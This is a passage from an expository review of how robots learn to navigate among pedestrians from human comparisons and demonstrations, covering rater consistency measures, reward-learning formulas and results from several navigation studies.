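Both policies used the same learning algorithm, IQL. The one trained on the learned reward succeeded in 25 of 30 trips, compared with six for the one trained on the handcrafted reward. With a second algorithm, TD3BC, the totals were nine and zero. The advantage over an ordinary lidar planner is less clear. That planner did as well as the learned policy at the crossing and slightly better in low light, but it failed every time in the hallway because lidar could not detect the glass.

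*HALO* shows that a cheap camera and simple answers can replace a laser sensor in some places, and work where the sensor fails. It gives less evidence about the robot's manners, because the researchers measured success, path length and similarity to a human operator's route but did not ask pedestrians what they thought. The robot also sometimes steered round an obstacle, lost sight of it and turned back into it.

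## How consistent are the raters?

A rater may answer the same question differently the second time, or after watching the same trip on another display. Two raters may also disagree about how a robot should behave. When engineers collect more answers for training, occasional mistakes will largely cancel out, but disagreements between raters will remain.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of questions that get the same answer both times. It can be high even when two raters' answers are unrelated. Suppose two people watch 100 trips and each calls 90 of them acceptable. If both chose their 90 at random, they would still agree on about 82 trips, because both would say "acceptable" on about 81 and "unacceptable" on about one.

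Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each answer. In the example, 82 per cent agreement gives a kappa of 0 and 91 per cent gives 0.5. When raters compare two trips, chance agreement is about 50 per cent if the program randomly chooses which trip comes first, so 75 per cent agreement gives a kappa of 0.5.

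Weighted kappa, which is used for scores on a scale, gives partial credit when two raters' scores are close. This credit can fall in proportion to the gap between the scores or to the square of the gap. The two versions give different values for the same data, so results from studies that use different weights aren't directly comparable.

### Asking the same person twice

SocNav2, the collection of scored four-second clips, has some of the best figures on rater consistency. Bachiller and colleagues tested four raters, who each scored 200 clips twice. Each pair of raters also had at least 609 clips in common. The table shows weighted kappa for their scores of how little the robot disturbed people. The diagonal compares each rater's first and second scores.

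| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Rater 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| Rater 2 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Rater 3 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| Rater 4 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.81 |

Raters 2 and 3 agreed with each other almost as well as with themselves. Rater 4 was about as self-consistent as rater 1 but agreed much less with the other raters, so carelessness can't explain the lower agreement. Rater 4 may have wanted something different from the robot, or may have used the slider differently.

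When the score also had to reflect progress towards the goal, self-consistency fell to between 0.71 and 0.76. Weighing politeness against progress is apparently harder than judging politeness alone, and raters have to weigh the two in most comparisons of whole trips. These raters also had written guidelines, which probably made them more consistent than people judging without any.

### The same trips on three displays

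In *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback*, each of the 31 participants judged 25 pairs of trips three times, once in virtual reality, once in a video from above and once in a first-person video. De Heuvel and colleagues drew each person's pairs from a pool of 500 and randomised the order of the displays. In virtual reality and the first-person video, participants watched from where the simulated person stood. In all three displays, they had to pick one trip from each pair and could not replay either.

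Participants felt more confident in their judgements in virtual reality than with either video. They also found it easier to express a preference there than with the first-person video, and got a clearer sense of the space. About 81 per cent ranked virtual reality as the most useful display, although no display stood out as the easiest to use.

| Displays compared | Same answer | Standard deviation between participants |
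|---|---|---|
| Virtual reality and view from above | 69.2% | 9.6 points |
| Virtual reality and first-person video | 68.6% | 11.8 points |
| View from above and first-person video | 67.0% | 14.2 points |

With chance agreement at 50 per cent, these figures correspond to kappas of only 0.34 to 0.38. They also imply that participants gave the same answer on all three displays for about 52 per cent of the pairs, compared with 25 per cent if they had answered at random.

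De Heuvel and colleagues conclude that preferences change with the display, and advise using one display throughout a study. The advice is sensible, but the data can't show that the display caused the changes, because nobody judged a pair twice on the same display. Participants might have changed just as many answers if they had watched the same video again.

### What 69 per cent could mean

Suppose a rater has a fixed favourite in each pair, picks the other trip by mistake with probability e, and makes each mistake independently. Two answers match if both are right or both are wrong:

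agreement = (1 − e)² + e²

Agreement of 69 per cent implies an error rate, e, of about 0.19, so raters who pick the wrong trip about one time in five would produce these results even if the display made no difference.

The assumptions behind the 19 per cent estimate could make it too low or too high. Mistakes are probably more common when two trips are nearly equal, and if so, the average error rate must be higher than 19 per cent to produce the same agreement. A rater who tends to choose the second trip could also make the same mistake on every display, and comparing the displays would not reveal it. If the display did change some preferences, however, fewer of the mismatches would be mistakes.

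The raters in *Robots in the City* (2026) were two AI models, not people, and they were less consistent when the images they compared swapped sides or when they had no strong preference. The models repeated their choice in 81 and 82 per cent of trials, but only in 74 and 75 per cent when the images swapped sides. Their choices between a delivery robot and a humanoid were very stable. They had no strong preference between a delivery robot and no robot, and one model repeated that choice only 52 per cent of the time after a swap.

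The lack of a "no preference" button probably explains some of the mismatches in the display study. PREDILECT's raters answered "none" in 13.75 per cent of cases. If participants in the display study had no preference for the same share of pairs and guessed, their guesses would account for about 7 of the 31 percentage points of disagreement.

The pattern of agreement gives little sign that the type of display affected raters' preferences. Virtual reality and the first-person video showed the trip from the same viewpoint, and the two videos used the same screen, but preferences matched no more often between either pair of displays than between the others. Ordinary inconsistency would produce this pattern, although display effects of similar size could too.

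The direction of the changes is better evidence for a display effect. When participants changed their answer between virtual reality and a video, they tended to choose the shorter, straighter trip in the video, on which the robot sometimes passed closer to the person. Random mistakes made equally often on both displays would not produce this tendency. But it could arise without any change in preference if people make fewer mistakes in virtual reality. For example, if everyone wants a wide pass but judges distances less accurately on a screen, most mismatches will pair a wide pass chosen in virtual reality with a narrow one chosen in the video. De Heuvel and colleagues did not test these differences for significance, because they hadn't controlled how the trips in each pair differed.

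Repeating ten pairs on the same display would have done much to show whether the display affected people's choices. The sessions took about an hour for 75 comparisons and the questionnaires, so the repeats would have added about eight minutes. If people also agreed with themselves 69 per cent of the time on a single display, there would be no need to assume a display effect.

### Three policies from three displays

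The table compares the policies trained on the answers from each display with a baseline that had no preference reward. It shows how often they collided and what routes they took in the 1,000 simulated trips.

| | Virtual reality | View from above | First-person video | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 5.8% | 5.8% | 4.9% | 5.2% |
| Time | 9.6 s | 9.7 s | 11.0 s | 9.8 s |
| Path length | 4.9 m | 4.9 m | 5.4 m | 4.9 m |
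| Area under the path (smaller is straighter) | 2.2 m² | 1.8 m² | 3.4 m² | 2.1 m² |

The collision rates differ so little that the gaps could easily be due to chance. The policies trained on virtual reality and on the view from above each had about six more collisions per 1,000 trips than the baseline, and the one trained on first-person video had about three fewer.

The routes differ more, and the researchers take this as evidence that the choice of display carries over into the robot's behaviour. But the policy trained on first-person video doesn't fit that explanation. Participants tended to choose shorter, straighter trips in the videos than in virtual reality, yet this policy took the longest and least direct routes. The researchers report only one policy for each display, so chance variation in training could explain much of the difference.

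### Watching the robot or standing in its way

How close people stand to a robot also affects how they judge it. For *Point of View* (2026), Agrawal, Akhtar and colleagues used virtual reality to show 24 people the same robot movements from above, from the position of the nearest pedestrian (passed at 0.95 m) and from that of a more distant one (passed at 2.53 m). Across three versions of the robot's behaviour, participants gave disturbance an average rating of 2.7 on a seven-point scale as the nearest pedestrian, 2.2 as the distant one and 2.3 from above. People judging from above therefore underestimated by about half a point how much the robot disturbed the person it passed most closely.

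In one version, the robot slowed down and nodded at the participant. This raised its sociability score from 3.50 to 4.48 from the nearest pedestrian's viewpoint, but the score from above stayed at 3.99. A reward function trained on ratings from above would not reward a gesture that people valued when they met the robot. The nod did not make the robot less disturbing, though.

FAPL's test with a real robot showed a similar divide, with people who stayed further away giving all the policies middling comfort scores. Older work is more reassuring about video. According to *Framing Effects on Privacy Concerns about a Home Telepresence Robot* (2019), Woods and colleagues found strong general agreement between people's reactions to a robot approaching in person and on video. Video may therefore be good enough for ranking clearly different approaches, even if it misses some of the discomfort of a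 close pass.

### Attitudes and places

Some people rate every robot lower. In Agrawal and colleagues' study, participants' unease about interacting with robots, reported beforehand, explained 39 per cent of the variation in sociability scores. This unease did not predict how disturbing they found the robot. Shiba and colleagues also observed that people's personal values about non-humanoid robots influenced which behaviour they preferred. If an anxious rater takes a point off every trip, the ratings need correcting, but comparisons between two of that rater's trips do not, because the point cancels out.

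Differences between countries are harder to establish. In the experiment behind *Bi3*, pairs of people built towers of blocks while a robot crossed the same small workspace using five controllers. The controller that predicted people's movements with a neural network had the highest average discomfort score of the five in Michigan (3.00 on a nine-point scale) and the lowest in Toulouse (2.28).

This apparent cultural difference could be due to the robots, since Michigan used a slim one weighing 24.5 kg and Toulouse used one weighing 227 kg. The Michigan averages also ranged only from 2.73 to 3.00, and only 17 people there shared their answers, so the ranking of the controllers could be due to chance. *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance* (2026) reports significantly more discomfort overall in Michigan, where people often reached around the small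 robot to pick up or place a block, and it got stuck near their workstations. Researchers would have to use the same robot in both countries to isolate the effect of culture.

### What 70 raters had in common

Trepella, Martini and colleagues (2025), in *Metrics vs Surveys*, recorded a real robot in eight situations, such as overtaking someone in a corridor or crossing a group's path. They recorded each situation three times with different controller settings and showed the recordings as 24 overhead animations. Seventy people from Italy, Spain and France rated, from 1 to 5, how unobtrusive, friendly and smooth the robot was and how well it avoided people in advance.

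In all eight situations, average scores differed significantly between the three recordings. Trepella and colleagues conclude that the ratings are consistent and reflect more than subjective bias. The ratings show that the group could tell the recordings apart, but individuals may still have disagreed a great deal. Suppose 49 of 70 people prefer one recording to another. Chance would produce a split this lopsided in only about one in 1,000 surveys, yet two people picked at random from the group would agree just 58 per cent of the time. The study doesn't report how much individuals agreed with each other or compare the three countries.

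The researchers also calculated 11 standard measures for each recording. Ratings were most closely related to the robot's distance from people, the time it spent in their intimate and social zones, its speed and its travel time. They were less closely related to "social work", which adds up the forces between robot and pedestrians in the social force model. None of the measures correlated strongly with smoothness, not even the robot's total change of heading, which should reflect it. Jafari, Nguyen and Liu (2026), in *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot–Pedestrian Encounters*, likewise found only moderate correlations between motion and comfort when volunteers met a robot one at a time.

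Trepella and colleagues then sorted the recordings into two groups by their ratings and, separately, by the 11 measures. They compared the groupings with the adjusted Rand index, which, like kappa, is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a match no better than chance. With all 11 measures, the index was −0.04, so the groupings matched no better than chance. The best selection of five measures reached 0.54. But the researchers had tried all 2,047 possible selections on the same 24 recordings, so some would match well by luck. The five measures need testing on new recordings before anyone uses them in place of raters.

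### What people object to

Zhou, Vroon and Kortuem (2024), in *Exploring Human Preferences for Adapting Inappropriate Robot Navigation Behaviors*, asked people what a robot should do after it has annoyed them. Twelve participants with design experience walked through a narrow laboratory crossroads six times while a hidden operator controlled the robot remotely. The participants pressed a button whenever the robot's behaviour seemed inappropriate, then watched recordings of those moments and explained their objections.

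The participants reported 139 incidents, but one reported only two, while two others reported 18 each. All of them had met the robot under the same six scripts, so much of this difference probably reflects how much each person would tolerate. They also objected to different things. One participant complained only about acceleration, while for two others more than 65 per cent of complaints were about the robot blocking their way.

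Blocking accounted for 59 incidents and acceleration for 48. Only five were about the robot being too close, although many handcrafted rewards penalise closeness. The paths were only 0.8 to 1.2 m wide, so participants may have accepted that the robot had to pass close to them.

In the interviews, participants most often wanted the robot to move away (60 of 148 suggestions) or stop (37). They tended to want it to slow down when they worried about safety, and to move away when it interfered with their route. Nobody suggested that they themselves should have moved differently.

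A week later, the same people rated 12 possible responses to each incident on a scale from −2 to 2. Moving aside and then stopping had the highest average rating, 1.19, and carrying on as before had the lowest, −1.43. Zhou and colleagues found that moving aside and stopping scored significantly higher than every other response. Their test probably overstates the certainty, because it relied on many incidents from the same 12 people. Participants also had to imagine the responses. The question format may have affected the results too, as it seems to have done in SortCMA's survey, where ratings and rankings favoured different robots. Still, moving aside and stopping looks like a reasonable default for a robot in a narrow hallway that can't tell what it has done wrong.

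### What inconsistency does to a learned reward

Raters' random mistakes make the learned reward function understate their preferences. Suppose a rater would prefer a wide pass 95 per cent of the time, but accidentally reverses 19 per cent of all answers. Only about 78 per cent of the recorded answers then favour the wide pass. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the fitted difference in reward shrinks from 2.9 to about 1.3.

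The wide pass still scores higher, so the program will learn the right order with enough answers. At this error rate, though, each answer provides at most about 0.3 bits of information.

When data is limited, even random mistakes can do lasting harm, as they did in Tien and colleagues' experiments with simulated robot arms. Random errors affected SortCMA less, but it was tuning a few numbers rather than training a neural network.

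Lasting disagreement has a different effect. Suppose half the residents of a building want the robot to stop when they approach, would accept it creeping forward, and dislike it driving on. The other half have the opposite order. Each of the three comparisons then splits evenly, so the fitted reward function gives all three behaviours the same score, as it would if nobody had a preference. The robot's choice would then depend on the task reward, and it would probably drive on because that is fastest.

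If 60 per cent of raters want the robot to stop, the reward function will slightly favour stopping. A policy that maximises this reward stops every time, so the minority never gets what it wants. Collecting ten times as many answers would make the 60 per cent estimate more precise but would not help the minority.

### Repeated questions, ties and personal rewards

Repeating questions helps separate mistakes from real differences in taste. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a benchmark in which people choose suitable actions for a robot, repeats 20 of its 1,800 scenarios and gives more weight to participants who answer the repeats consistently. It treats differences between participants as preferences rather than errors. But careless participants can also be consistent. Someone who always picks the faster robot without looking at the pedestrians would get full weight.

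A few repeats are also weak evidence of any one rater's consistency. *FARPLS* (2024), a system for comparing robot-arm movements, includes ten consistency checks among 115 pairs. A rater who repeats 69 per cent of their answers in the long run could easily score anywhere from 50 to 90 per cent on ten checks. The average over many raters is much more reliable.

Repeating questions can help correct mistakes as well as measure them. With a 19 per cent error rate, the majority of three independent answers is wrong about 9 per cent of the time. But this requires three answers per question, and a program that can combine answers about similar trips may learn more from three different pairs than from one pair repeated three times.

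Letting raters say "no preference" has almost no downside. In *Hand-centric Human-to-Robot Trajectory Transfer from Video Demonstrations via Object Category-agnostic Temporal Localization* (2026), a study of robots doing manual tasks, ten people compared clips on a scale with a neutral midpoint. One method won about 70 per cent of all comparisons but 80 per cent of those where people had a preference, which implies that about 13 per cent were ties. If raters had been forced to choose, they would have guessed in those cases, and a program trained on their answers would have treated the guesses as real preferences.

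Engineers can also estimate an error rate for each rater while fitting the reward function:

P(rater k answers "A") = e_k + (1 − 2e_k) × P(A preferred)

Here e_k is the rate at which rater k reverses an answer by mistake. The program then gives less weight to careless raters without excluding them. However, if it uses one reward function for everyone, it will give a high error rate to a rater who consistently disagrees with the others, even if that rater is careful. This could happen to rater 4 in SocNav2. The screening for SN26 had the same weakness because it removed people who disagreed with the group. Comparing each rater's error rate with their answers to repeated questions would distinguish careless raters from consistent dissenters.

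Learning a separate reward for each person avoids the averaging. In *Learning Personalized Human-Aware Robot Navigation Using Virtual Reality Demonstrations* (2022), one participant wanted the robot to pass in a smooth curve within their field of view, and another wanted it to follow the wall and keep a greater distance. The policies trained for them reproduced these differences. Those participants taught by demonstration, but comparisons could also personalise a robot if it has little to learn. Twenty answers at 0.3 bits each provide at most 6 bits, enough to choose between 64 candidate rewards. That might be enough to adjust a few settings, as in Choi and colleagues' café robot, but not to train a neural network from scratch.

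Learning a separate reward for each person suits a robot in someone's home better than a robot in a shared hallway. A parcel robot in a hallway would have to recognise each resident, and it might meet two at once who want opposite things, so someone would have to decide whose preference counts. Ratings would help more than comparisons with that decision, because they show how strongly each resident feels.

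## Do preferences teach better navigation than demonstrations?

Researchers used demonstrations to teach robots to move among people years before FAPL learned from comparisons. The two methods are closely related, because a program can turn either demonstrations or comparisons into a reward function with nearly the same formula. They differ more in what people must do to provide the data and in what the program can learn from it.

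### From demonstrations to a reward function

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function under which the demonstrated behaviour makes sense. Many functions fit. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, makes every trajectory equally good, including the demonstrated ones. The maximum-entropy method, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues published in 2008, narrows the choice. The model has to match the demonstrations' averages for chosen features, such as clearance and travel time, and otherwise spreads probability over the possible trajectories as evenly as it can. The probability that a person takes trajectory x is then

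p(x) = exp(−θ · f(x)) / Z

Here f(x) lists the features of the trajectory and θ holds a weight for each. The weighted sum of the features, θ · f(x), is a cost, or a reward with the sign reversed. Z is the sum of exp(−cost) over every trajectory the person could have taken, which makes the probabilities sum to 1. To find the weights, the program compares the average feature values its model predicts with those in the demonstrations. If the model's pedestrians spend more time close to others than the real ones did, the program raises the weight on closeness.

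Suppose 20 pedestrians pass someone in a hallway. Fifteen leave 1.2 m of clearance and take 10 seconds, four leave 0.5 m and take 8 seconds, and one leaves 0.5 m and takes 10 seconds. If these are the only possible trips, the fitted model reproduces the proportions exactly. The wide pass is 15 times as common as the narrow pass of the same duration, so the extra 0.7 m of clearance is worth ln 15, or 2.7 points. The quick narrow pass is four times as common as the slow one, so saving two seconds is worth ln 4, or 1.4 points. A saved second is therefore worth about 18 cm of clearance.

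When a person chooses between only two trips, the formula becomes the Bradley-Terry model. A demonstration is a choice from all the trips that were possible, which is why one demonstration can teach so much. Without the slow, narrow trip, the program could not have told whether the pedestrians wanted room or just disliked hurrying.

The formula assumes that the operator could have taken any other trip and chose this one largely because they preferred it. That assumption fails if the operator is clumsy or the joystick is confusing.

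### Pedestrians and a wheelchair driver

Kretzschmar, Spies and colleagues applied the method to people walking in *Socially Compliant Mobile Robot Navigation via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). Their features were travel time, speed, acceleration, and closeness to other people and obstacles. They modelled everyone's paths jointly because each person's path depends on the others'. A second set of weights covered either-or decisions, such as which side to pass on and whether to walk between members of a group. Most navigation rewards have no feature for splitting a group, but a robot can use this one only if it recognises the group first.

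There are infinitely many possible trajectories, so the program estimates its averages from random samples. A sampler that starts with a pass on the left rarely reaches a pass on the right, because the trajectories in between collide with the other person. Kretzschmar and colleagues therefore sampled each way of passing separately.

For one dataset, four people walked between numbered spots for an hour, reading and memorising newspaper articles at each so that they wouldn't think about how they walked. This gave 81 joint trajectories. Another 71 came from 12 minutes of recordings at a hotel entrance. Ten people then watched animations and judged whether each showed real pedestrians. They judged 79 per cent of the real recordings to be human, along with 68 per cent of the learned model's trajectories and 35 per cent of the social force model's.

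Kretzschmar and colleagues also replaced one of three people in recorded hallway encounters with their planner. It came within 0.34 m of the other two on average and never had to stop. A conventional planner with a minimum distance of 0.8 m found no way through in 60 per cent of the time steps. With a minimum of 0.2 m, it got through but came within 0.16 m of the other people.

The learned planner solved the freezing problem by moving the way people move around each other. But 0.34 m is well inside Hall's intimate zone, and the people in the recordings had made room for another pedestrian, not a robot. The researchers used the same model to drive a robotic wheelchair among real people, but did not ask them how comfortable they were.

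Demonstrators can also steer the robot itself. Kim and Pineau (2015), in *Socially Adaptive Path Planning in Human Environments Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, recorded an expert driving a robotic wheelchair through a busy laboratory 17 times, for one to three minutes each time. The program divided the area ahead into cells and learned a penalty for entering each one, based on how crowded the cell was, whether people were moving into or out of it, and how far it was from the goal.

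Under the learned weights, if two cells are equally far from the goal, a crowded cell that is emptying has a cost of −1.0, and an empty cell that is about to fill has a cost of 0.8. The wheelchair therefore steers towards the place a crossing pedestrian is leaving and passes behind them. The table shows the average closest distance to a pedestrian over ten runs, measured from centre to centre. The conventional planner avoided people's current positions.

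| Situation | Human driver | Learned cost | Conventional planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person approaching | 1.64 m | 1.62 m | 1.16 m |
| One person crossing from the side | 1.49 m | 1.50 m | 0.75 m |
| Several people | 1.00 m | 1.13 m | 0.86 m |
| Busy university hallway | 0.97 m | 1.06 m | 0.73 m |

After learning from less than an hour of human driving in a laboratory, the program matched the driver's distances, even in a hallway where it had not been trained. The hallway figures are less clear than the others because the wheelchair's rider could take over. The rider gave 18 per cent of the commands with the learned cost and 68 per cent with the conventional planner.

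Kim and Pineau count a path as socially adaptive if it resembles one a person would plan. Their tests therefore measure how well the wheelchair copied its driver, not whether the driver was considerate. The wheelchair also moved at a constant speed, so it could not learn from the demonstrations to slow down for people.

### Later demonstration methods

In both studies, engineers had to list the features. Fahad, Chen and Guo, in *Learning How Pedestrians Navigate*, replaced the weighted sum with a neural network and trained it on a large public dataset of pedestrian trajectories. Baghi and Dudek (2021), in *Sample Efficient Social Navigation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also learned from observed human trajectories and aimed to make training more efficient. The method in *Learning Implicit Social Navigation Behavior using Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) needs only a few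 demonstrations. It learns a map of costs from the trajectories and the shape of the surroundings, and a separate controller then follows a path through the map. In a simulated narrow crossing, the robot learned to yield to an oncoming person and avoid deadlocks.

Larger collections of robot demonstrations include SCAND, the Socially Compliant Navigation Dataset, which Karnan, Nair and colleagues published in 2022. It contains 8.7 hours of driving over 25 miles, with four people steering a four-legged robot and a wheeled one, indoors and outdoors. Such recordings show how people react to an actual robot, which footage of pedestrians cannot. But any norms a program learns from SCAND come from four drivers.

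The performance of programs that copy demonstrations can also depend heavily on where they were trained. In *SOCIALGYM*, Holtz and Biswas (2021) compared several learning methods in a simulator where the robot chose whether to stop, drive on, follow someone or overtake them. A scripted policy provided the demonstrations. The table shows how often each policy reached its goal in time without a collision, over 2,000 trips per map.

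| Policy | Learned from | Original map | New map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning, which copies actions | Demonstrations | 92.3% | 49.9% |
| GAIL, which learns to pass for the demonstrator | Demonstrations | 83.3% | 18.9% |
| PIPS, which writes a short program | Demonstrations | 88.9% | 89.2% |
| PPO | Handcrafted reward | 55.1% | 47.2% |
| DQN | Handcrafted reward | 54.1% | 8.8% |
| The scripted demonstrator | | 89.4% | 92.4% |

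On the original map, every demonstration method beat PPO and DQN, the two policies trained on a handcrafted reward. Behaviour cloning and GAIL did much worse on the new map, although the scripted demonstrator did slightly better there. The results may understate how well the handcrafted reward can work, since PPO and DQN trained for only 84,000 time steps, whereas Holk and colleagues trained PPO for 500,000 in PREDILECT.

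Chance in training also seems to matter a great deal. In a smaller test, behaviour cloning succeeded on 70 per cent of trips after learning from 38,800 steps of demonstrations, 16 per cent after 116,600 and 84 per cent after 155,400. Training only one policy per teaching method could therefore easily make a worse method look better.

### Drawing paths in virtual reality

The 24 participants in *Learning Personalized Human-Aware Robot Navigation Using Virtual Reality Demonstrations* needed no driving skill because they drew the robot's path on the floor with a handheld controller and set its speed with the trigger. The robot then drove the path, and the participant kept it or drew it again. Each participant did this in a virtual room and a virtual corridor, drawing three to five paths for each of four standing positions in each place, or 24 to 40 in all, in about 20 minutes. Participants rated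 the drawing method 4.5 out of 5 for being intuitive.

The program trained a separate policy for each person and place by combining imitation with reinforcement learning. The imitation part reduced the squared difference between the policy's actions and the demonstrated ones. The reinforcement learning part maximised a simple reward that penalised collisions and running out of time. The reward for reaching the goal applied only to the demonstrated trips. If it had also applied to the robot's own trips, the robot would have learned the shortest path instead of the one the person had drawn.

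Drawing a trajectory can express wishes that comparing a few pairs would barely reveal. One participant had the robot approach slowly and speed up after passing, and the trained policy did the same. The policy also behaved sensibly from new starting points and with the person standing elsewhere.

In virtual reality, participants rated their personalised policy significantly better than two conventional planners for comfort, closeness and overall preference. They then watched it on a real robot and gave it 4.5 out of 5 for comfort and 4.3 for reflecting their preferences. However, everyone saw the personalised policy last, so they may have become used to the robot by then.

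Neither planner had learned from people, so the test can't separate the value of personal demonstrations from the value of demonstrations in general. Participants kept the robot 1.1 m away on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.2 m, so an ordinary planner set to that distance might have pleased many of them. The shapes of their paths varied much more. Showing each participant a policy trained on someone else's paths would have revealed how much that variation matters.

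### Turning demonstrations up or down

Someone who has drawn a path may not want the robot to follow it every time. In *Learning Adaptive Multi-Objective Robot Navigation with Demonstrations*, de Heuvel, Sethuraman and Bennewitz (2024) trained a single policy that takes three weights as input: one each for resembling the demonstrations, keeping away from the person and saving time. Users can change the weights without retraining the robot. Rewards for approaching the goal and avoiding collisions always apply in full.

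To turn demonstrations into a reward, the program makes its own comparisons. It first learns to copy the demonstrations, then drives the copy with more and more random actions mixed in, up to 20 per cent. It assumes that a trip with fewer random actions is better than one with more, and fits a reward function to these pairs with the Bradley-Terry model. No rater has to answer anything. The function gives each step a score from 0 to 1, which the program converts into a penalty:

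r_demo = 10 · (score − 1)

The paper's version of this formula has an extra minus sign, which would reward the robot for departing from the demonstrations. The robot behaved as intended, so the extra sign is probably just a typo.

In all 1,000 demonstrations, the robot followed the same script among randomly placed obstacles. It drove straight at the person, circled them at 1 m, then headed for the goal. With all the adjustable weight on distance, the trained robot's closest approach to the person averaged 1.18 m, compared with 0.64 m for a policy that had only the basic rewards. With all the weight on the demonstrations, its path came closest to the scripted one. The robot reached its goal in every test at every setting, and adjusting the weights also worked on two real robots.

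The experiment shows that the adjustment works technically, but not whether people would find a setting they liked, because nobody demonstrated anything by hand or rated the robot. The automatic comparisons are also limited because random actions make a trip clumsy, which is different from making it rude. Training a robot on a reward fitted to these comparisons can make it drive like the demonstrator without revealing which parts of the demonstration people cared about.

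### No direct contest in navigation

None of these navigation studies had the same people teach the same robot for the same length of time with both preferences and demonstrations. The FAPL study compared its method with ORCA and with policies trained on handcrafted rewards, but not with methods that learn from demonstrations. Like Holtz and Biswas, it found that learning from people, or from a stand-in for them, beat a handcrafted reward. But the two studies' results can't be combined to rank preferences against demonstrations, because they used different simulators, different rewards and differently trained baselines.

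CHOP comes closest to showing that preferences teach better navigation than demonstrations, because its robots did better after copying the routes that raters preferred than after copying an operator's routes. But the raters' options included the operator's routes, so their judgements supplemented the demonstrations instead of replacing them. Collecting those judgements also took a great deal of extra labour. FlowPilot's corrections supplemented demonstrations too. These results show that judgements can improve on a demonstration, but not that judgements alone would have done better.

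A fair test would not be hard to set up. Each participant could spend 20 minutes drawing paths, 20 minutes comparing trips and 20 minutes doing some of each, all in the same simulator. The researchers would train several policies from each session, with the same network and task reward, and then have other people encounter the robots without knowing how each was trained.

### Five demonstrations or fifteen comparisons

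For a comparison with real people, we have to look to robot arms. In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) asked 15 people to teach an arm to reach a target while keeping low and avoiding a block. Each person taught it twice. In one session they gave five demonstrations by steering the arm with a keyboard, and in the other they gave one demonstration and answered 15 comparisons.

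The researchers chose these numbers so that a simulated user would teach the reward about equally well in either session. Both sessions included one demonstration, so four more demonstrations were worth about 15 comparisons, or roughly four comparisons each. Real participants, however, significantly preferred the arm that had learned partly from comparisons (p = 0.02) and would rather use that system again (p = 0.02).

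Many participants had trouble steering the arm. The arm trained only on demonstrations often didn't move toward the target. In several cases the program had put too much weight on avoiding the block, and in one of the two test layouts the block was closer to the arm than in training. The penalty for going near the block then outweighed the reward for reaching the target.

The formula used to learn from demonstrations may have contributed to that failure. The version Palan and colleagues print for inferring weights from demonstrations leaves out Z, the total over all the alternatives. Without Z, the program doesn't compare the demonstration with what else the person could have done. If the arm stays far from the block, the program gives distance from the block a high weight, even if every sensible path would have stayed just as far away. If the demonstration-only system used this formula,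 the study partly measured the effect of omitting Z rather than a weakness of demonstrations.

Participants didn't find the mixed system easier to use, even though it required less steering. The program took about 45 seconds to generate each query, so they spent about 11 minutes waiting. Drawing queries from a prepared pool would remove most of this delay. One participant also found the pairs hard to interpret.

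How much of this applies to navigation depends on why the demonstrations failed. Bad steering should matter less with a wheeled robot, especially if people can draw its path. Learning from a single layout is just as risky in corridors, and two of Holtz and Biswas's demonstration learners failed this way. Kim and Pineau's wheelchair did work in a new hallway, probably because its features described the crowd's movement rather than the building's layout.

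### What each method asks of people

Participants drew 24 to 40 paths in 20 minutes. In that time, they could have answered about 16 comparisons at PREDILECT's pace, or 25 at the pace of the study that compared displays. If raters err as often as that study's results might imply, 25 answers provide fewer than eight bits of information. Drawing therefore looks like the better use of time for a robot that has to learn one person's wishes quickly, if a virtual-reality headset is available.

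Footage of pedestrians takes even less effort to collect, because the people in it don't have to do anything. Kretzschmar and colleagues got 71 encounters from twelve minutes of footage at a hotel entrance. Comparisons have the advantage when many people should have a say, because a company can send the same videos to hundreds of residents, including those who could not or would not steer a robot.

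### Bad behaviour and missing reasons

Demonstrations contain some evidence about bad behaviour, even though nobody demonstrates it. In the maximum-entropy formula, each trajectory that people could have taken but didn't counts slightly against the features that set it apart. If no pedestrian ever cuts between two people who are talking, the penalty for splitting a group rises. But behaviour can also be missing from demonstrations because it is unusual. Pedestrians seldom stop and wait for someone who is still 8 m away, so a program could learn to penalise waiting about as much as barging through, whereas a rater who sees both can say which is worse.

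Unlike pure imitation, reinforcement learning on a learned reward also lets the robot practise recovering from its mistakes, whether that reward came from demonstrations or comparisons.

Neither demonstrations nor comparisons determine the reward completely. With both, the scale of the learned reward depends on how consistent people are. If people in the hallway example always chose the wide pass, its learned value would grow without limit. Both methods also fail when the program lacks a relevant input, such as whether two people are talking.

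Demonstrations can also conflict without anyone being wrong. One participant in the virtual-reality study drew paths both in front of and behind the same standing position. The policy mostly used one side, but the participant may not have cared which side the robot took. One comparison with an "about equal" button could have shown whether they had a preference.

### Walking people and rolling robots

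A person can stop or sidestep almost at once, while a wheeled robot needs time to change speed and has to turn before it can move sideways. *Continuously learning where to go next from observing pedestrians* (Manivannan, 2022) deals with this by combining a neural network with a conventional planner. The network uses observations of how people walk to output where the robot should be a moment later, and the planner then finds movements that the robot can carry out without hitting anyone.

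This solves the mechanical half of the problem but not the social half, because people may not want a robot to do what a pedestrian would. Kretzschmar and colleagues' model assumes that everyone cooperates to avoid a collision, as pedestrians normally do. But no participant in Zhou and colleagues' study of annoying robots suggested that they themselves should have moved differently. A robot that expects people to help avoid a collision may therefore be relying on a norm that people apply only to each other.

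Demonstrations with the robot itself avoid both difficulties, and so do comparisons of its trips.

### A norm or a taste

Some norms, such as keeping right, are considerate only where other people follow them. Someone judging a video at home may not think about which side the robot takes, so watching pedestrians is the natural way to learn such a convention. Manivannan's robot keeps learning from the people around it, and in simulation it adapted to groups with different habits without forgetting those it had learned earlier.

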